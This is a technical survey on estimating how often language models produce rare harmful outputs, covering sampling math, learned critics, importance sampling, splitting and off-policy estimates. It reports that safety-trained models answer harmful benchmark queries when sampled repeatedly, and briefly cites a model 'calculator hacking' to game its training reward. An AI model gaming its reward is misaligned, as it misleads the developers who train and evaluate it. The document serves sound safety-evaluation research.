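# Estimating how often a language model produces rare harmful outputs, with and without learned critics

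## What is being estimated, and why counting harmful outputs is not enough

A large language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine draws the next token from that distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce many different responses, and a model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still occasionally comply. Safety training has made compliance uncommon but has not ruled it out. Estimating how often it still happens is a problem of rare-event estimation, which researchers have long studied in finance, manufacturing and physical simulation but only recently in language models.

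The rate of harmful outputs matters because people use these systems so heavily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day, and one with a probability of one in a billion would occur two or three times. A developer might accept two or three failures a day but not 2,500. However, a test of several thousand responses would most likely find no failures in either case.

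### The harm probability, and two sources of rarity

The *policy* is the model together with its sampling settings, treated as a probability distribution over responses. At temperature 1.0 the routine draws tokens with exactly the probabilities that the model assigns. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and greedy decoding, the limiting case, always takes the likeliest one, so that each prompt has a single response. Two temperatures make two policies, which may have quite different rates of harm. A *judge* labels each finished response harmful or not. It may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and its mistakes (the subject of a later section) pass straight into any estimate. Write $c$ for the prompt, $p$ for the policy, and $h(x)=1$ when the judge labels response $x$ harmful. The *harm probability* is

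$$\mu = \Pr_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\left[h(x)=1\right].$$

This μ is defined for one fixed prompt, and it is small because the model rarely samples a harmful response to that prompt. Harm can also be rare because the prompts that cause it are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal ideation or intent. If a model responded badly to 1% of the messages suggesting psychosis or mania, those failures would occur at a rate of one in a million over all traffic, but a hundred responses to a typical message of that kind would probably include at least one failure.

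The quantity to estimate for a distribution of prompts is the average of μ over that distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate such averages at OpenAI by plain sampling. They take the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, have an unreleased model write the next response to each, and report the share that an automated grader marks as misbehaviour. They use about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, which lets them work with rates of a few per 100,000. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2. They attribute most of that gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have removed.

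Sampling one response per prompt is enough to estimate the average risk, but not how that risk is spread across prompts. A rate of $10^{-5}$ could come from one prompt in 100,000 that always draws a harmful response, or from every prompt carrying a risk of $10^{-5}$. A prompt's risk can also change greatly with its wording, so a tiny μ for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the harm probability of a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes at $1.3\times10^{-7}$ for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. For the most harmful of 25 innocent rewordings, the estimate was 0.28.

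### What counting costs

The obvious way to estimate μ is to draw $n$ independent responses from the policy and report the harmful share. This is the *Monte Carlo estimate*,

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i).$$

It is right on average at any sample size. Its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/n$, so its standard error as a fraction of the true value is

$$\text{relative standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}}.$$

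For small $\mu$, this relative error is close to $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$, where $n\mu$ is the expected number of harmful responses. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many harmful responses turn up. A 10% relative error needs about a hundred of them, which takes about ten million samples at $\mu=10^{-5}$. Liu and colleagues give a figure of about a million samples for an event this rare, but that would produce only about ten harmful responses and a relative error near 32%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a 10% relative error at $\mu=10^{-9}$ takes about $10^{11}$ samples. If each response runs to 500 tokens, even the ten million samples for a single prompt at $\mu=10^{-5}$ contain five billion tokens, all of which the judge has to process.

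Often the sample contains no harmful responses. The Monte Carlo estimate is then zero, which is almost certainly wrong, but the sample still gives an upper bound on the true rate μ. The chance of $n$ harmless responses in a row is $(1-\mu)^n$, or roughly $e^{-n\mu}$, which falls to 5% when $n\mu$ is about 3. Zero harmful responses in $n$ samples therefore bound μ at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. It works well for $n$ above 30. With ten thousand harmless responses, the upper bound is $3\times10^{-4}$, thirty times the rate of $10^{-5}$ in the example.

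| Harm probability μ | Samples for a 10% relative error | Clean samples needed to bound the rate at μ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^{5}$ | $3\times10^{3}$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | $10^{7}$ | $3\times10^{5}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | $10^{9}$ | $3\times10^{7}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{11}$ | $3\times10^{9}$ |

### Rare harm in safety-trained models

This would matter little if safety-trained models were reliably safe on the prompts where they appear safe. Angell and colleagues tested whether they are, using 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. They used the queries as written, with no jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a refusal). Each of five open models answered every query once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. The benchmark's own judge graded the responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a grade of 0.75 or more counted as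 harmful.

| Model | Queries answered harmfully, greedy decoding | Queries answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns compare different decoding policies as well as different sample sizes. But at temperature 1.0 alone, the share of queries with a harmful answer also rose steadily with the number of samples, so the change in decoding cannot explain the whole gap. More sampling also changed the order of the models. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample counts but less safe beyond about 1,000 samples per query.

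A query that gives a harmful response at least once in 10,000 draws could have any of a wide range of harmful-response rates μ. The chance of at least one harmful response in $k$ draws is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, which for 10,000 draws is 63% when μ is $10^{-4}$ and about 10% when μ is $10^{-5}$. If exactly one of the 10,000 responses is harmful, the exact 95% confidence interval for μ runs from about $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5.6\times10^{-4}$, a more than two hundredfold range. With ten harmful responses, the estimate is $10^{-3}$ and the interval runs from about $4.8\times10^{-4}$ to $1.8\times10^{-3}$. Likewise, a judge that mislabelled one safe response in 10,000 on average would flag 63% of queries whose responses were all safe. The counts are therefore good evidence that testing one response per query misses a great deal of harm, but weaker evidence of how much.

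Other work supports this. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), models with high scores on a shallow test all had non-zero failure rates when sampled repeatedly, and models that had scored similarly differed more under repeated sampling. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures on fixed prompts even with conservative sampling settings, and concluded that three or fewer samples per prompt cannot establish reliability. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model gave 100 answers to each of 50 requests at temperature 0.8, and the measured success rate varied sharply with the scoring procedure.

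### Harm probability partway through a response

Counting uses only the judge's verdict on each finished response. A response that opens with a refusal and one that opens by listing materials both count as zero if neither ends up harmful, even though the second came much closer to being harmful. Using this difference requires a harm probability for unfinished text. Let a *prefix* $s$ be the prompt and the part of the response written so far. Its *prefix harm probability* $\psi(s)$ is the probability that the response ends up harmful if the policy continues from there. Liu and colleagues call this quantity the "prefix value function".

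For a finished response, ψ is just the judge's label, 0 or 1. For any earlier prefix it is the average of ψ over the possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability under the policy:

$$\psi(s) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid s)\,\psi(s,u),$$

where $(s,u)$ is the prefix with token $u$ added. For the bare prompt, ψ is μ itself. Suppose the policy opens with a refusal 99.99% of the time, after which ψ is one in a million, and with "Sure" the remaining 0.01%, after which ψ is 0.3. Then μ is $0.9999\times10^{-6}+0.0001\times0.3$, or about $3.1\times10^{-5}$, and nearly all of it comes through an opening that the policy takes once in 10,000 responses.

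The recursion would give μ exactly, without sampling, but the sum has too many terms to compute. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, a 2019-era model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible responses of only ten tokens. This motivates learning an approximation. A *critic* is a trained model that takes a prefix and predicts ψ. In training under a safety constraint, the target is often expected future cost instead of a probability, and the critic is then called a *cost critic*.

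A critic forecasts what the policy will do after a given prefix, whereas cost models and judges score finished text. A *cost model* is a trained model that takes a complete response and returns a number for how harmful it is. A judge takes the same response and returns a yes or a no, so a cost model with a cut-off can serve as a judge, as the StrongREJECT grader does with its threshold of 0.75. The critic's correct output changes whenever the policy changes, even if the standard of harm stays the same. A cost critic learns from the cost model's scores, so at best it can forecast those scores, including their errors. A person can check a judge's label by reading the response, but checking a critic's prediction of $10^{-5}$ for some prefix requires sampling millions of continuations.

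Harmful responses are also scarce when training the critic. Ordinary sampling yields about one per $1/\mu$ draws, so Yang and colleagues regard learning such a scorer as "a difficult rare-event problem in its own right". We should therefore expect some error in the critic, and its effect depends on how the critic is used. A *plug-in estimate* of μ is the critic's prediction at the bare prompt, so any error in that prediction is an error in the estimate. The critic can instead be used to choose where to sample, with μ estimated from the observed outcomes.

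### Importance sampling

The other way around the cost of counting is to draw responses from a distribution that produces more harm, and to correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. The substitute distribution $q$ is the *proposal*; Angell and colleagues, for instance, make one by altering the model's internal activations so that it refuses less. Each response drawn from $q$ gets an *importance weight*, its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the proposal, and the estimate is the weighted share of harm:

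$$\hat\mu_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,h(x_i), \qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}=\prod_{t}\frac{p(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})}.$$

The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every harmful response the policy can produce. A common variant, the self-normalised estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which introduces a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. If μ is again $10^{-5}$, and the proposal produces harm one time in ten while keeping the harmful responses in the same proportions as the policy does, then every harmful response has weight $10^{-4}$. A 10% error then takes about a thousand samples, compared with ten million by counting.

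Real proposals do not keep those proportions. The weight is a product over tokens, so small differences compound: a ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens multiplies up to more than 17,000. If the proposal neglects some harmful responses that the policy favours, most samples will miss them and the estimate will usually come out too low, until one of them appears with an enormous weight and throws it far too high. The standard diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted set is worth, for which practitioners use

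$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show that this formula only loosely approximates the quantity it stands for, partly because it doesn't depend on which event is being estimated. This is a serious defect when harm is rare. For a thousand samples from the near-ideal proposal above, the formula gives about 900, although those samples estimate μ about as precisely as ten million draws from the policy. For a thousand samples from the policy itself, all the weights are 1 and the formula gives the maximum of 1,000, although the samples most likely include no harmful responses. Yang and colleagues therefore also compute the ratio of effective to actual sample size over the harmful samples alone,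 once there are enough of them. Even this ratio can be high when the proposal misses a whole class of harmful responses, because responses that are never sampled contribute no weight to the calculation.

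## Mathematical analysis: a critic used as the answer and a critic used as a guide

A plug-in estimate uses the critic's output as the answer, so it contains all of the critic's error. When the critic only guides the sampling, its errors make the estimate noisier but leave it correct on average, as long as every harmful response can still be sampled.

A small example shows how much the two uses can differ. Suppose a response begins with either token A or token B, and the critic's estimate is exact after A but only one tenth of the true value after B.

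| First token | Probability under the policy | True ψ after the token | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| B | 0.01 | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-3}$ |

The harm probability is $\mu = 0.99\times10^{-5} + 0.01\times10^{-2}$, or about $1.10\times10^{-4}$. About 91% of it comes from B, although the policy chooses B in only 1% of responses.

### The critic's prediction as the estimate

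Write $V(s)$ for the critic's prediction at prefix $s$. If the critic's predictions are consistent from one token to the next, its prediction for the bare prompt is the average of its predictions after the first token. The plug-in estimate is then $0.99\times10^{-5}+0.01\times10^{-3}=1.99\times10^{-5}$, which is 82% too low. More generally, for a prompt $c$,

$$V(c)-\mu=\sum_u p(u\mid c)\,\bigl[V(c,u)-\psi(c,u)\bigr].$$

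The bias is the critic's average error, weighted by how often the policy takes each branch. It depends on the absolute, not relative, size of each error, so mistakes on dangerous prefixes dominate. Rating A ten times too low would lower the estimate by $8.9\times10^{-6}$, while the same relative mistake on B would lower it by $9\times10^{-5}$, even though the policy takes A 99 times as often.

Sampling more responses does not reduce this bias, and the prediction does not indicate its size. In *Foresight*, Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of rare transitions in simulated molecules and physical fields. Their trained classifier could give a plug-in estimate without further simulation, but they note that this estimate would be "biased under miscalibration" and have no error bar.

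The plug-in estimate's one advantage is that it has no sampling noise. In the example, counting needs about 13,600 responses before its typical (root-mean-square) error falls to 82% of μ. With fewer responses, even this badly biased critic gives the smaller typical error. Counting is more accurate beyond that point and keeps improving as responses are added.

### Why a guide's errors cancel

Now let the critic shape a proposal $q$, from which the evaluator draws responses. Each response counts with its importance weight, $p(x)/q(x)$. The average value of the resulting estimate is

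$$\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)=\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0}p(x)\,h(x).$$

The proposal $q$ cancels, along with the critic's errors, so the right-hand side equals μ whenever $q$ gives some probability to every harmful response the policy can produce. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) rely on this property in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, where they use a learned failure predictor to test simulated driving and walking agents. As long as the predictor stays above zero, its errors affect only the method's efficiency.

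The cancellation also assumes that the evaluator fixes the critic before drawing the responses used in the estimate, a condition that Fan and colleagues include in their proof of unbiasedness. The argument would fail if the evaluator retrained the critic on some responses and then reweighted those same responses with the new critic. A doubly robust estimate combines the two uses of the critic by adding a weighted correction to the critic's prediction.

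### The proposal with no sampling noise

Since every proposal that reaches all the harm is right on average, the best one is the one with the least variance. That is the policy restricted to harmful responses:

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,h(x)}{\mu}.$$

Every response drawn from $q^*$ is harmful and has weight $p(x)/q^*(x)=\mu$, so a single response gives the exact answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so sampling from $q^*$ requires its next-token probabilities, which are

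$$q^*(u\mid s)=p(u\mid s)\,\frac{\psi(s,u)}{\psi(s)}.$$

This rule multiplies each token's probability under the policy by ψ after the token over ψ before it. The results sum to one because $\psi(s)$ is the policy's average of $\psi(s,u)$. Over a whole response, with $s_0$ the bare prompt and $s_T$ the finished text, the ratios telescope:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\psi(s_t)}{\psi(s_{t-1})}=\frac{\psi(s_T)}{\psi(s_0)}=\frac{h(x)}{\mu}.$$

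Multiplying by $p(x)$ gives back $q^*(x)$. In the example, the rule chooses B with probability $0.01\times0.01/\mu$, or 0.91, which is B's share of the harm. It then adjusts every later token so that the response always ends in harm.

The construction is older than language models. *Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks* (2008) uses it for random walks, and Corso, Kim and colleagues derive the same rule for testing autonomous systems in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022). Rose, Mair and Garrahan show in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) that a distribution conditioned on a rare outcome can always be written exactly as a product of step-by-step probabilities of this kind, but they note that these are hard to calculate for complex problems.

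The rule is circular, because at the first token the denominator $\psi(s_0)$ is μ, the quantity to be estimated. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) rejects the ideal proposal as impractical for this reason in engineering reliability, and Yang and colleagues point out the same circularity for language models. An evaluator can avoid the denominator by multiplying each token's probability by $V(s,u)$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. The critic then affects the proposal only through the ratios between its predictions for competing tokens. *Path-ZVA* (2018) takes a similar approach for models of highly reliable systems, replacing the unknown probabilities with an approximation. Using only ratios makes the problem easier but doesn't remove the circularity, because if the ratios were exactly correct at every prefix, the weight of any sampled response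 would equal μ.

Applying the rule directly also requires evaluating the critic for every token in the vocabulary at every step. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) avoids this by training the proposal itself as a language model. The critic's values, which the paper calls "twist functions," then follow from the ratio of the two models' token probabilities.

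With an imperfect critic, the weights show exactly how guided sampling repairs the critic's mistakes. Let $c(s)=\sum_u p(u\mid s)V(s,u)$ be the critic's average prediction one token ahead. If the critic gives finished harmful responses a value of 1, the weight of a harmful response is

$$w(x)=c(s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{c(s_t)}{V(s_t)}.$$

The first factor, $c(s_0)$, is the plug-in estimate. Each later factor is the critic's average prediction one token ahead divided by its current prediction, so it equals 1 wherever the two agree.

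Suppose the critic in the example is wrong only at B and exact at every other prefix. A harmful response through A then has weight $1.99\times10^{-5}$, the plug-in value. For a response through B, the critic's predictions one token later average $10^{-2}$, ten times its prediction at B, so the weight rises to $1.99\times10^{-4}$. The proposal chooses the two branches almost equally often, and the average weight is $1.10\times10^{-4}$, the correct value. Reaching a 10% relative error would take about 66 responses, compared with about 910,000 by counting. This case is optimistic because a real critic makes some error at almost every token, and those errors multiply.

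### Tilting only the beginning of a response

An evaluator can limit this compounding by adjusting only the beginning of each response, such as the first few tokens, and letting the policy finish it. Uesato and colleagues work under a similar restriction, choosing the starting conditions of each test but not the randomness that follows. The best proposal then differs from the zero-variance rule, because even a well-chosen beginning may not lead to harm.

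Let $u$ be the part that the evaluator controls, and $\psi(u)$ the probability of harm when the policy continues from it. A sampled response contributes $p(u)/q(u)$ with probability $\psi(u)$ and zero otherwise. The variance of the estimate from $n$ responses is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_u\frac{p(u)^2\,\psi(u)}{q(u)}-\mu^2\right).$$

Only the sum depends on $q$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

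$$\left(\sum_u p(u)\sqrt{\psi(u)}\right)^2=\left(\sum_u\frac{p(u)\sqrt{\psi(u)}}{\sqrt{q(u)}}\,\sqrt{q(u)}\right)^2\le\sum_u\frac{p(u)^2\,\psi(u)}{q(u)}\cdot\sum_u q(u).$$

The last factor is 1, so the left-hand side is a lower bound for every proposal. The two sides are equal when $q(u)$ is proportional to $p(u)\sqrt{\psi(u)}$, which is therefore the best proposal. Uesato and colleagues prove this rule for binary failures. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) generalizes it to any numerical outcome and applies it to a wind-turbine simulator with its own internal randomness. If the controlled part fully determines the outcome, ψ is always 0 or 1, so $\sqrt{\psi} = \psi$ and the rule gives the zero-variance proposal again.

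Tilting by ψ itself would go too far here. For a tilt by $\psi^{a}$, the sum in the variance becomes

$$\left(\sum_u p(u)\,\psi(u)^{a}\right)\left(\sum_u p(u)\,\psi(u)^{1-a}\right),$$

which has the same value for $a$ and $1-a$. At $a=0$, which is plain sampling, it equals μ. It therefore also equals μ at $a=1$, so a full tilt on the beginning alone has exactly the variance of plain sampling. The minimum lies halfway between, at the square root.

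In the example, exact square-root tilting of the first token draws B 24% of the time instead of 1% and reduces the variance by a factor of 6.4. With the critic that rates B ten times too low, B is drawn 9.2% of the time and the variance falls by a factor of 5.1. Reaching a 10% relative error takes about 141,000 responses with exact ψ and about 180,000 with the faulty critic. The error that made the plug-in estimate 82% too low therefore makes the guided estimate need about 27% more responses.

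| Critic's prediction after B (true value $10^{-2}$) | Plug-in estimate (true value $1.10\times10^{-4}$) | Guided responses starting with B | Variance of the guided estimate, compared with counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | $1.01\times10^{-3}$ | 50% | 5.1 times lower |
| $10^{-2}$ | $1.10\times10^{-4}$ | 24% | 6.4 times lower |
| $10^{-3}$ | $1.99\times10^{-5}$ | 9.2% | 5.1 times lower |
| $10^{-5}$ | $1.00\times10^{-5}$ | 1% | equal |
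| $10^{-7}$ | $9.90\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1% | 9.1 times higher |

Rating B ten times too high increases the variance exactly as much as rating it ten times too low. Guidance becomes worse than plain sampling only when the critic ranks B below A, which requires an error of more than a thousandfold. An error common to both branches adds no variance. If the critic were ten times too low on both A and B, the plug-in estimate would be 90% too low, but the proposal would not change, because rescaling cancels the common factor. Uesato and colleagues therefore conclude that the shape of the learned predictor matters more than its magnitude.

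Even with exact ψ, the gain is modest because only one in a hundred responses that start with B ends in harm. Exact tilting makes harmful responses 22 times as common but reduces the variance by a factor of only 6.4, because a harmful response that starts with A now has about 32 times the weight of one that starts with B. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that producing the rare event more often does not by itself improve an estimate.

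### Splitting a rare event into less rare steps

A critic can also guide sampling without any change to the policy's token probabilities. Splitting treats harm as the last of a series of nested events $E_1\supset E_2\supset\dots\supset E_K$, each less rare given the one before:

$$\mu=\Pr(E_1)\,\Pr(E_2\mid E_1)\cdots\Pr(E_K\mid E_{K-1}).$$

Here $E_k$ could mean that the critic's prediction has passed the $k$-th of a series of rising thresholds at some point in the response, with the judge's label deciding the final event. Suppose μ is $10^{-6}$ and there are six steps with probability 0.1 each. With $n$ partial responses at each step, the squared relative error is about $6\times9/n$, so a 10% relative error requires 5,400 partial responses per step, or 32,400 in total. Counting would require a hundred million responses for the same error. This calculation assumes that all prefixes reaching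 a given threshold have the same chance of reaching the next, which is only approximately true.

*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) describes the basic procedure. When a partial trajectory first crosses a threshold, the algorithm replaces it with several copies, which share its weight and continue independently. The estimate is the total weight of the copies that reach the rare event, and it is unbiased exactly when the copies' expected total weight equals the original's weight. The weights never exceed one, whereas importance sampling weights have no such limit. However, the number of copies can grow exponentially if the thresholds are badly placed.

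Adaptive versions set the thresholds during the run, repeatedly discarding the trajectories that have made the least progress and branching new ones from the rest. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that a properly implemented version gives the right estimate on average, whatever function measures progress and however many trajectories it runs. A bad critic therefore increases the variance here too, but adds no bias. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), splitting guided by the exact success probability, which corresponds to ψ, had nearly ideal variance. Adaptive splitting uses only the order in which the critic ranks prefixes, so rating B at $10^{-3}$ instead of $10^{-2}$ would not change its choice between A and B. The weighted ensemble method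 that Liu and colleagues apply to language models likewise samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards promising prefixes.

Splitting depends on harm developing in stages. It can copy a prefix only after the policy has produced it, so if nearly all the harm follows an opening that the policy produces once in a million responses, splitting can't help until that opening appears by chance. Importance sampling can make the opening common from the start.

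### How many samples a proposal needs

Variance can exaggerate the number of samples a proposal needs, because very rare samples with enormous weights may dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, instead ask when an estimate is likely to be close to the truth. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write $p_h(x)=p(x)h(x)/\mu$ for the distribution of the policy's harmful responses. The divergence of the proposal from it is

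$$D(p_h\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p_h(x)\log\frac{p_h(x)}{q(x)},$$

and the number of samples needed is roughly $e^{D}$. More precisely, suppose that $\log\,(p_h/q)$ typically varies by about $r$ across harmful responses. Then a sample somewhat larger than $e^{D+r}$ is enough, and one somewhat smaller than $e^{D-r}$ is likely to give too low an estimate.

For plain sampling, $q$ is the policy itself. The ratio $p_h(x)/p(x)$ is then $1/\mu$ for every harmful response, so $D=\log(1/\mu)$ and $e^D=1/\mu$, which is the familiar number of samples needed for counting. For the zero-variance proposal, $D$ is 0 and one sample is enough. The theorem gives the rough number of samples at which estimates begin to work, but a particular accuracy can require more. Counting needs a hundred times as many samples to reach a 10% error.

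Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replace this rough threshold with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As the event becomes rarer, the estimate's relative error goes to zero if and only if $n$ becomes much larger than $p_h(x)/q(x)$ for almost all harmful responses, weighted by how often the policy would produce them. For plain sampling, the condition is that $n\mu$ grows without limit.

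The full tilt on the first token shows why the distinction matters, even though it has the same variance as counting. A sample of 10,000 responses contains about 91 harmful ones through B and usually none through A. A typical estimate is therefore about $1.0\times10^{-4}$, which is 9% too low, with a further random error of about 10%. In just under 1% of runs, a harmful response through A appears with a weight of 11 and makes the estimate about eleven times too high. Those runs account for nearly all of the variance. Counting with 10,000 responses is far less useful, because it produces only one harmful response on average and often none. An evaluator who can tolerate a rare, large overestimate may reasonably prefer the full tilt to the square root.

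For long responses, the KL divergence can be used to work out how good the proposal has to be at each token. The total divergence $D$ is the sum of the average divergences at each token along harmful responses. Keeping $e^{D}$ below 10,000 requires a total below 9.2, which is an average of less than 0.046 per token for a 200-token response. Fan and colleagues point out that the variance grows at least exponentially with the total, since the squared relative error is at least $(e^{D}-1)/n$. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the method they use, slows this growth by periodically copying promising partial samples and resetting their weights.

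### When the critic rules out a harmful branch

Guided sampling loses its main advantage if the critic predicts exactly zero for B. The proposal then never samples B, and the estimate converges to $9.9\times10^{-6}$, the same as the plug-in estimate and 91% too low. Its variance is one eleventh that of counting, so judged by variance alone it looks better than any of the correct estimates.

A prediction just above zero restores the guarantee that the estimate is right on average, but may help little in practice. Suppose the critic predicts $10^{-15}$ for B and the evaluator uses square-root tilting to draw a million responses. The proposal samples B about once in ten million draws, so nine runs in ten contain no response that starts with B. Such a run typically contains about ten harmful responses, all through A and with a weight of 0.99. The effective sample size equals the actual sample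 size, and the estimated relative error is about 32%, but the estimate is near $10^{-5}$, one eleventh of the true value. About one run in a thousand contains a harmful response through B, whose weight of 99,000 raises the estimate to about 0.1. The method is right on average because these rare, enormous overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

Most of the remaining runs contain a harmless response that starts with B, and its huge weight sharply reduces the effective sample size. An evaluator would notice the problem in those runs, but not in the nine out of ten that have no response starting with B. The average weight in those is 0.99 instead of 1, and the ordinary variation in weights across longer responses would easily hide that gap.

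Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the usual check, which estimates the variance from the sampled weights, inherently has this weakness. For any fixed tolerance, the check is likely to pass by a sample size that does not depend on the problem, although the sample size actually required can be arbitrarily large. They suggest checking the largest single weight's share of the total weight instead. However, they also construct a case where this check fails because the proposal almost never draws the one outcome that holds half of the target probability, much like the neglected branch B.

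Arief and colleagues find the same danger in general-purpose rare-event methods, including splitting, when applied to driving systems and other black boxes. They therefore estimate an upper bound instead of the probability itself, using a classifier designed never to miss a failure. Their guarantee relies on a geometric property of the failure region that has no obvious counterpart in text.

A simpler safeguard is to draw a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the responses from the policy itself and compute the weights from the combined distribution. Corso and colleagues call this defensive importance sampling. The combined distribution gives every response a probability of at least $\varepsilon p(x)$, so no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$, and the variance is at most about $1/\varepsilon$ times that of counting. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the critic that rates B ten times too low still reduces the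 variance by a factor of 4.9, compared with 5.1 without the safeguard. With the critic that gives B zero, the estimate is again correct on average, but its variance is 9.2 times that of counting. A small sample can still miss the harm through B, since 10,000 responses drawn with that critic contain on average only 0.1 harmful responses through B.

Bréhier and colleagues recommend comparing estimates that use different guides. The estimates should agree on average, so a clear disagreement means at least one has not converged. In some of their splitting experiments, the confidence intervals from different guides did not overlap until they had run the algorithm many times, an effect known as "apparent bias". The comparison is less informative when the guides are critics that share training data, because they may all neglect the same branch.

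## Mathematical analysis: off-policy and doubly robust estimates when harm is rare

In guided sampling, the evaluator designs a proposal that produces harmful responses more often. Sometimes the evaluator must instead use existing responses from another policy, usually an earlier version of the same model. An *off-policy estimate* uses one policy's responses to estimate another policy's harm probability. The algebra is the same as in importance sampling, with the old policy as the proposal, but nobody chose the old policy for this purpose, so it may be a poor proposal.

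### When old responses must stand in for new ones

Statisticians developed off-policy methods for settings such as medicine and advertising, where trying out a new policy can be dangerous or costly. Language models rarely fit that description. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) points out that generating text from a new model is cheap but grading it is expensive, so old responses are worth reusing mainly for their labels. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) addresses the case where people have labelled an earlier model's responses and the developer wants to evaluate a newer model without paying for labels again. When harm is rare, the harmful examples are also worth keeping because they are hard to replace. At a harm probability of $10^{-5}$, finding another hundred means generating and judging about ten million more responses.

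The same problem arises throughout reinforcement learning, where one program samples responses and another uses them to update the model. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes how the sampling program often keeps older weights for several updates. Any estimate of the current policy's harm rate from those responses, including the expected cost in a safety constraint, is therefore off-policy.

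The usefulness of the old responses depends on whether training made harm more or less likely. Suppose safety training cut a prompt's harm probability from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$ by making every harmful response a hundred times less likely. The old model is then a good proposal distribution. Each harmful response in its log has a weight of 0.01, and 100,000 old responses give a 10% relative error, while the same error would require ten million new responses. If training instead raised the harm probability from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, the weights would be 100, and the evaluator would need ten million old responses to match 100,000 new ones. The log would also contain no examples of failures that the old model never produced.

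### How the weights grow with length

Let $b$ be the old policy, $s_t$ the prefix after $t$ tokens, $\rho_t=p(x_t\mid s_{t-1})/b(x_t\mid s_{t-1})$ the ratio at token $t$, and $w_t=\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t$ the product of the ratios through token $t$. The importance-sampling estimate given earlier is sequence-level because it weights each label by $w_T$, the ratio for the whole response.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) also gives a per-step version for tasks with a reward $r_t$ at each step. The weight $w_t$ on each reward uses only the ratios up to that step, so a trajectory contributes $\sum_t w_t r_t$. If the label arrives with the last token, the per-step and whole-trajectory estimates are identical. The per-step version helps if the judge can mark the token at which a response becomes harmful and nothing later can undo the harm.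 For example, if a 500-token response gives dangerous instructions by token 50, its weight uses only 50 ratios.
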